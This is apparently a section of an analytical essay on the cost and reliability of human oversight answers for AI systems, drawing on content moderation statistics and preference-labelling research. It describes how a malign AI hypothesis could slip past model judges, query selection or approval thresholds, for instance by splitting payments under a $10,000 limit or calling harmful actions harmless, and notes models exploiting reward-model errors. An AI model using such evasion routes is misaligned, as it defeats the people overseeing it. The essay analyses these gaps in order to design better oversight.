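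Content moderation teams handle surges by moving staff. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), its reviewers work around the clock in over 80 languages, and the company can quickly redeploy them if demand jumps in one country. This works because other countries are usually quiet. A hypothesis shared by every copy of an AI system could cause a surge of questions to overseers everywhere at once.

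### Answers that serve more than once

Answers also accumulate, as long as the old ones stay valid. A budget of 40 million dependable answers a year comes to 400 million over ten years.

One answer can also settle many cases. If several people report the same Facebook post as illegal, Meta applies the first reviewer's decision to the duplicate reports. Meta uses software to remove close copies of material it has already identified as breaking the rules, and trains classifiers on reviewers' decisions. The table shows how far automation had replaced individual human decisions about posts and comments in the European Union in the first half of 2025. The last column gives the share of appealed removals that Meta reversed.

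| Reason for removal | Removals | Automated | Reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 16% |
| All reasons | 23.8 million | 81% | 35% |

For each spam removal that wasn't automated, there were 176 spam removals in total, a gain of 2.2 powers of ten. The same ratio was 5.3 for all removals, or 0.7 powers of ten, and 1.1 for violence and incitement, which is hardly any gain. Spam is repetitive, whereas whether a comment is a threat or a joke between friends depends on who wrote it and to whom.

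If a learner chooses what to ask, its questions would probably be more like the threats, because it asks only about cases that earlier answers haven't settled. Reusing those answers therefore does little to reduce the work of answering the questions that remain.

### Moderators and contact centres

Content moderation offers the largest official counts of decisions about what to allow. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to file a statement of reasons when they restrict a user's content. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* shows 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days, 43% of them for fully automated decisions. If people had made all the others, that would be more than four billion human decisions a year.

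The true number is much lower. Many of the statements concern goods for sale. A website that sorts them by month, also called *DSA Transparency Database*, shows hundreds of millions a month from Google Shopping alone. The labels for automation are also unreliable. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined 630 million statements from eight social networks. Facebook and Instagram labelled none of theirs as fully automated, despite reporting extensive automation elsewhere. X labelled practically all of its decisions as manual and reported making them on the day the content appeared, a combination Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

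Meta's own report is a better source. It lists about 14.6 million actions in the EU over six months that were not automated, including account closures and removals of posts, marketplace listings and advertisements (the advertisement figure includes Instagram). That raises the precedent for volume to about 29 million a year, 20 times the number of comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2.

Even this undercounts reviewers' work, because they also check material that they leave up. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. The other 6.1 million come to about 13 per working day for each of its 3,738 moderators, who must be judging many more items than that. TikTok had 6,354 moderators in October 2024 and has since cut their number by about two fifths.

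The number of reviewers gives a rough upper estimate. Meta lists about 7,900 for the EU's official languages and another 4,600 who review material, such as nudity, that requires no language skills, though many of them also cover other parts of the world. If all 12,500 spent 1,500 hours a year reviewing and took one minute per item, they would make 1.1 billion judgements, nearly three orders of magnitude more than the Llama 2 collection contains. This is also close to the 770 million single labels that $1 billion would buy, so one company already has a workforce of about the size needed to produce them.

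Many of these judgements are wrong. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. For bullying and violence, where people made most of the decisions, Facebook reversed about 17% of appealed removals. Users appeal when they think a decision is wrong, so the error rate across all removals should be lower. Reversals equalled 3.6% of all removals in those two categories, but users don't appeal every mistake.

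Error rates based on all content look far better but are much less informative. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. People produced hundreds of billions of items, so this could still mean hundreds of millions of mistakes. Trujillo and colleagues give Facebook's own figures for its automated systems, which were 100% accurate after rounding but caught only 52% of the content that broke the rules. Almost all content is harmless, as with permission prompts, so missing nearly half of the violations barely lowers the accuracy.

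Appealed cases are probably the closest match to oversight queries, because in each one somebody disputes the answer. If reviewers are right about 85% of the time on such cases and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of nine reviewers is wrong less than 1% of the time. If each reviewer also takes a minute to judge a question, Meta's 12,500 reviewers could give about 125 million dependable answers a year, about three times the 40 million that $1 billion buys at $25 each.

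Contact centres answer questions while the customer waits. A centre with 1,000 employees who each spend 1,500 hours a year on six-minute calls would take 15 million calls a year, roughly ten times the size of the Llama 2 collection. But an employee can usually look up the refund policy or the delivery date, whereas the overseer of a learner that asks questions often has to decide something that no existing rule covers.

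## How far can the human answers be stretched?

A developer that can't afford enough human answers could let a model answer some of the questions, choose more carefully which questions to send to people, or use each human answer many times. These savings are easiest to compare with query budgets when both are expressed in bits. Halving the number of human answers, or the price of each, saves one bit. A 130-fold saving is about seven bits, and a thousandfold saving is about ten.

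### Replacing a human's answer with a model's

Banerjee and colleagues spent equal amounts of money on human and synthetic (machine-made) preference data, then compared the models they trained on each. For the synthetic data, a small language model was given a random persona and wrote a conversation with two possible final replies. A larger model then voted 32 times on which reply was better, and the majority decided. Each synthetic example cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries, while they estimated that a human label cost $1.30. At these prices, synthetic data saves about seven bits for helpfulness and six for summaries.

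Votes account for almost all of the synthetic price. With one vote instead of 32, a helpfulness example would cost about a twentieth of a cent, and the saving would rise to more than 11 bits.

The researchers trained three models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000. For $1,000, they could buy 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones. They also trained each model on 10,000 human examples, worth $13,000. For 2,048 test prompts, another language model then compared each trained model's answer with a reference answer. The win rate is how often it picked the trained model's answer.

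| Task | Synthetic data | Human data, up to $1,000 | Human data, $13,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | most of the improvement within a few hundred dollars | little or no improvement | beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models |
| Summaries | most of the improvement within $100 | little improvement, and one model got worse | below the best synthetic result for all three |

Adding more synthetic data soon stopped helping. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79% at the $1,000 budget, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that the quality of the synthetic data limits the gains, because every example came from the same small generator and the same judge.

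Human data improved the models slowly, and small amounts could do harm. Qwen's win rate on summaries was 41% before training. It fell to 20% with 230 human examples, recovered to 42% with 6,000, and reached 53% with 12,000. Those 12,000 examples would cost $15,600. The source of the data also mattered, since training on the Stanford dataset of Reddit votes made all three models worse at helpfulness.

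The ratio of prices overstates how much a developer saves for a model of the same quality. On helpfulness, $200 of synthetic data gave good results, but $13,000 of human data gave better ones for two models. These prices differ by a factor of 65, or six bits. The saving at equal quality could be smaller, because human data may match the synthetic data's results at some untested budget between $1,000 and $13,000.

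All of these win rates depend on a model's judgement. To check it, two of the researchers judged 50 of the same comparisons for each task. The model agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time on helpfulness, and 78% and 66% of the time on summaries. The two researchers agreed with each other about as often, 80% of the time on helpfulness and 60% on summaries.

If mistakes are independent, 80% agreement between the two people implies that each is right about 89% of the time. The model's average agreement with them on helpfulness, 74%, then implies that the model is right about 81% of the time:

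0.89 × 0.81 + 0.11 × 0.19 ≈ 74%

With so few comparisons, this is only a rough estimate. An accuracy of 81% can be good enough for training data, but it is far below the 99% assumed for a dependable answer. The human check also covered only the model that scored the results, not the one that supplied the training labels.

The experiment used only small models. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether a stronger generator or judge would raise the limit on synthetic data, and whether larger models would respond to the data the same way.

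### Choosing which questions reach a person

A developer can also buy fewer labels and choose them better. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, matched the performance of a standard training method with about half as many human preference labels, a reduction of one bit. Google DeepMind's Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report that earlier work of this kind reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five, and that their own method reduced it by a much larger factor.

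Their reward model contains 100 small predictors. For each prompt, a language model writes 16 answers, and the system asks for a choice between the two answers on which the predictors disagree most. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. A choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would provide almost no information, so the system would ask about "positive" and "Neutral" instead.

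This method did as well with fewer than 20,000 choices as conventional training did with 200,000, which saves at least 3.3 bits. By extending the two curves, Asghari and colleagues project that a million choices with this method would match a billion with conventional training, which would save ten bits. A billion is 5,000 times the largest number of choices they used.

Better selection accounts for only part of the measured saving. The new method also updated the language model after every 64 choices, whereas conventional training collected all its choices on the original model's answers. A reward model, rather than people, made the choices and scored the results. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Google had trained it on real human feedback. Its random errors were independent from one choice to the next, unlike the mistakes that human labelers share.

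The system also asked about every prompt and chose only which two answers to compare. A deployed agent has less freedom to design an informative question, because it has to ask about the situation it is in.

Google Research (2025) put an even larger figure, 10,000-fold, in the title of a post about its own labelling. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, a blog post by joejoe1313 (2025), summarises the method. A language model first labels a large pool of examples, and software finds similar examples that received opposite labels. Experts label only those, the developers retrain the model, and the cycle repeats. In the experiments, 250 to 450 expert labels replaced about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers, and the model's agreement with experts was 55% to 65% higher. The 10,000-fold figure is the maximum for systems already in use.

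Replacing 100,000 labels with 250 to 450 expert labels reduces the number of labels by about eight bits. The saving in money is smaller. If each expert label took five minutes at Mercor's average pay, it would cost about $8 instead of $1.30, and the saving would be between five and six bits.

Selection doesn't always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared one method of active selection with random choice on four models of up to seven billion parameters. Selection brought no consistent improvement, and each round of choosing and training took about 20 times as long. Selection was most useful for Gemma-2B, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when pairs were chosen at random. The method favoured pairs of answers that the model already scored far apart, whereas Asghari and colleagues looked for disagreement between predictors. The two results are therefore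 compatible, but they show that the saving depends heavily on the method.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, also favoured cases that a model found clear. They trained a small model on some of the human labels in Anthropic's 2022 data, had it label the rest, and weighted each label by the small model's confidence. A label with a 55% chance of being right, by the small model's estimate, got a weight of 0.1, and one with a 95% chance got 0.9. With 20% of the human labels, about 34,000, this method gave better results than standard training on all of them. The test was limited because another reward model scored the results and each result came from a single training run.

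| Method | Reduction | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues, price of a helpfulness example | about 130-fold | 7 |
| Ji and colleagues, number of labels | about 2-fold | 1 |
| Afzali and colleagues, number of labels | 5-fold | 2.3 |
| Asghari and colleagues, measured number of labels | over 10-fold | over 3.3 |
| Asghari and colleagues, projected number of labels | 1,000-fold | 10 |
| Google Research, labels in experiments | about 220- to 400-fold | 8 to 9 |
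| Google Research, systems in use | up to 10,000-fold | up to 13 |
| Oh and colleagues, number of labels | no consistent reduction | about 0 |

### Using each answer again

A reward model lets developers use human judgements many times. In Asghari and colleagues' system, each human choice improves the reward model, which then scores all 16 answers to that prompt and 16 answers to another prompt that nobody has judged. That makes 32 scores per choice, which would be a gain of five bits if every score were as good as a human judgement. The researchers got worse results when they trained the language model directly on the choices, without a reward model.

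The small model that Afzali and colleagues trained can likewise label any number of new pairs, but the more strongly developers train against such a model's scores, the more its mistakes matter. When Oh and colleagues trained models to satisfy a weak reward model, the models learned to exploit its errors. Their win rate according to that reward model often rose above 90%, while their accuracy on standard tests of general ability fell by more than ten percentage points.

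Reusing an answer across copies of a system can save even more. If a million copies face the same question, one answer replaces a million, which saves about 20 bits, but the saving falls to zero if every copy faces a different question. Meta's moderation figures also vary widely, from about 7.5 bits for spam to about 0.2 bits for violence and incitement. Reusing answers also spreads mistakes. If a labeler wrongly approves a payment, a million invoice programs could all make that payment.

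### Do the savings apply to a worst-case guarantee?

The experiments measured average quality, but a safety guarantee has to cover rare disasters. In Banerjee and colleagues' test of 2,048 prompts, one disastrous answer would lower the win rate by less than 0.05 percentage points. A method could therefore save seven bits with no visible loss of quality and still remove the protection the queries were supposed to provide.

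Selection and reuse also don't lower the number of queries in Kosoy's bound, because her learner already queries only when it has to and keeps every answer.

The same budget would buy more answers if they came from a model, because those are cheaper. At the synthetic price for helpfulness, $1 billion would buy about 98 billion answers, or 36.5 bits. That would be enough for a weight ratio of about 2³⁶ if the model's answers were reliable enough for the algorithm. Christiano feared a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰, which is more than 60 bits higher.

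Reliability is the main difficulty, because a model judge may share the error it is supposed to catch. Suppose the invoice program asks a judge about the stranger's forged order. If both models learned from similar text and similar human labels, whatever makes the forgery convincing to one could also convince the other. The judge might also contain a malign hypothesis of its own, which could approve the payment on purpose.

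Banerjee and colleagues compared their judge with a newer, larger model from a different developer. On helpfulness, the two models agreed 84% of the time, more often than the first judge agreed with either person. But after correction for chance, the models' agreement was 0.44, about the same as the first judge's agreement with the two people (0.43 and 0.50). The higher raw figure is therefore weak evidence that models share errors that people don't make. These were all ordinary comparisons, so they are also a poor guide to a question that a malign hypothesis has picked because judges get it wrong.

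Selecting which questions to ask creates a different problem, because people can't stop an action they are never asked about. Asghari and colleagues' 100 predictors all read the prompt and answers through the same large network, and differ only in small parts added at the end. If that network misses the sign that an order is forged, all 100 predictors could classify the order as normal. The formal asking learner avoids this by assuming that the true hypothesis is among those it consults, which isn't guaranteed for a set of 100 similar predictors.

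Confidence weighting is even less suitable for safety, although it may work well for training. Afzali and colleagues' method gives the least weight to cases where the small model has low confidence, which are the ones a learner that can ask questions would send to a person. It gives the most weight to high-confidence labels, including wrong ones.

Theory also suggests that average savings can disappear in the worst case. Sekhari and colleagues prove a smaller upper limit on their learner's queries when situations are drawn at random from a fixed source than when an adversary chooses them. The limit for the adversarial case depends on a measure of difficulty that can be almost as large as the number of hypotheses. Although malign hypotheses don't choose the situations, they can choose where to disagree with the truth, as in Christiano's example with N hypotheses.

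Other guarantees for active selection depend on how hard the problem is. Ji and colleagues prove a bound on the number of queries that grows with the inverse square of the smallest gap in value between the best action and a worse one, so a gap ten times smaller makes the bound 100 times larger. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), which covers uses such as medical assistance where each label may require an expert, also gives a guarantee that depends on the problem. We therefore can't assume that a saving measured on chatbot replies will hold for a problem that contains malign hypotheses.

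### Reserving people for high stakes

A developer could have a model answer routine queries, much as classifiers now review coding agents' requests, and have people answer those where a mistake would be serious.

Suppose a system makes a billion queries a year and has a budget of $1 billion. A model could answer all of them for about $10 million. The other $990 million would buy 39.6 million dependable human answers, enough for one query in 25. Without the model, the budget would cover only 40 million queries, so using both covers 25 times as many, a gain of 4.6 bits.

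Whether the scheme is safe depends on how it sorts the queries. Suppose people would stop 99% of attempted betrayals, but the sorting sends only 90% of them to a person and the model approves the rest. The chance of stopping a betrayal is then

90% × 99% ≈ 89%

The chance of failure has risen from 1% to 11%, even though people still answer every query the system has marked as serious. Sending a random 1% of the remaining queries to people would help measure how often the model makes ordinary mistakes, but it would have only about a 1% chance of catching a single betrayal.

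Banerjee and colleagues found little benefit from combining human and synthetic data. They split $13,000 between the two, with 95% to 99% going to human data, and the mixtures usually did worse than the better source alone. For Llama's summaries, the mixtures had win rates of 52% to 56%, compared with 59% for human data and 72% for synthetic data. But they put both kinds of data into one training set and didn't send the hardest or most serious cases to people. They suggest that future work study small amounts of targeted human data.

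Sorting actions by what they could do is safer than sorting them by how confident a model is. The invoice program could have a fixed rule that the owner must approve any payment above $10,000. The stranger's demand for the firm's entire bank balance would then reach the owner even if every predictor classified it as routine. A malign hypothesis might evade this rule by approving many payments of $9,999, so the rule would also need to limit the total that the program can pay without approval.

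Such rules are harder to write for an agent that can do almost anything on a computer. Sending every irreversible action to a person would be too expensive at the scale of OpenRouter's agents, so the rule would have to cover only the few that could do serious harm. Something other than the agent would have to identify those actions, because an agent following a malign hypothesis would have every reason to describe its action as harmless.
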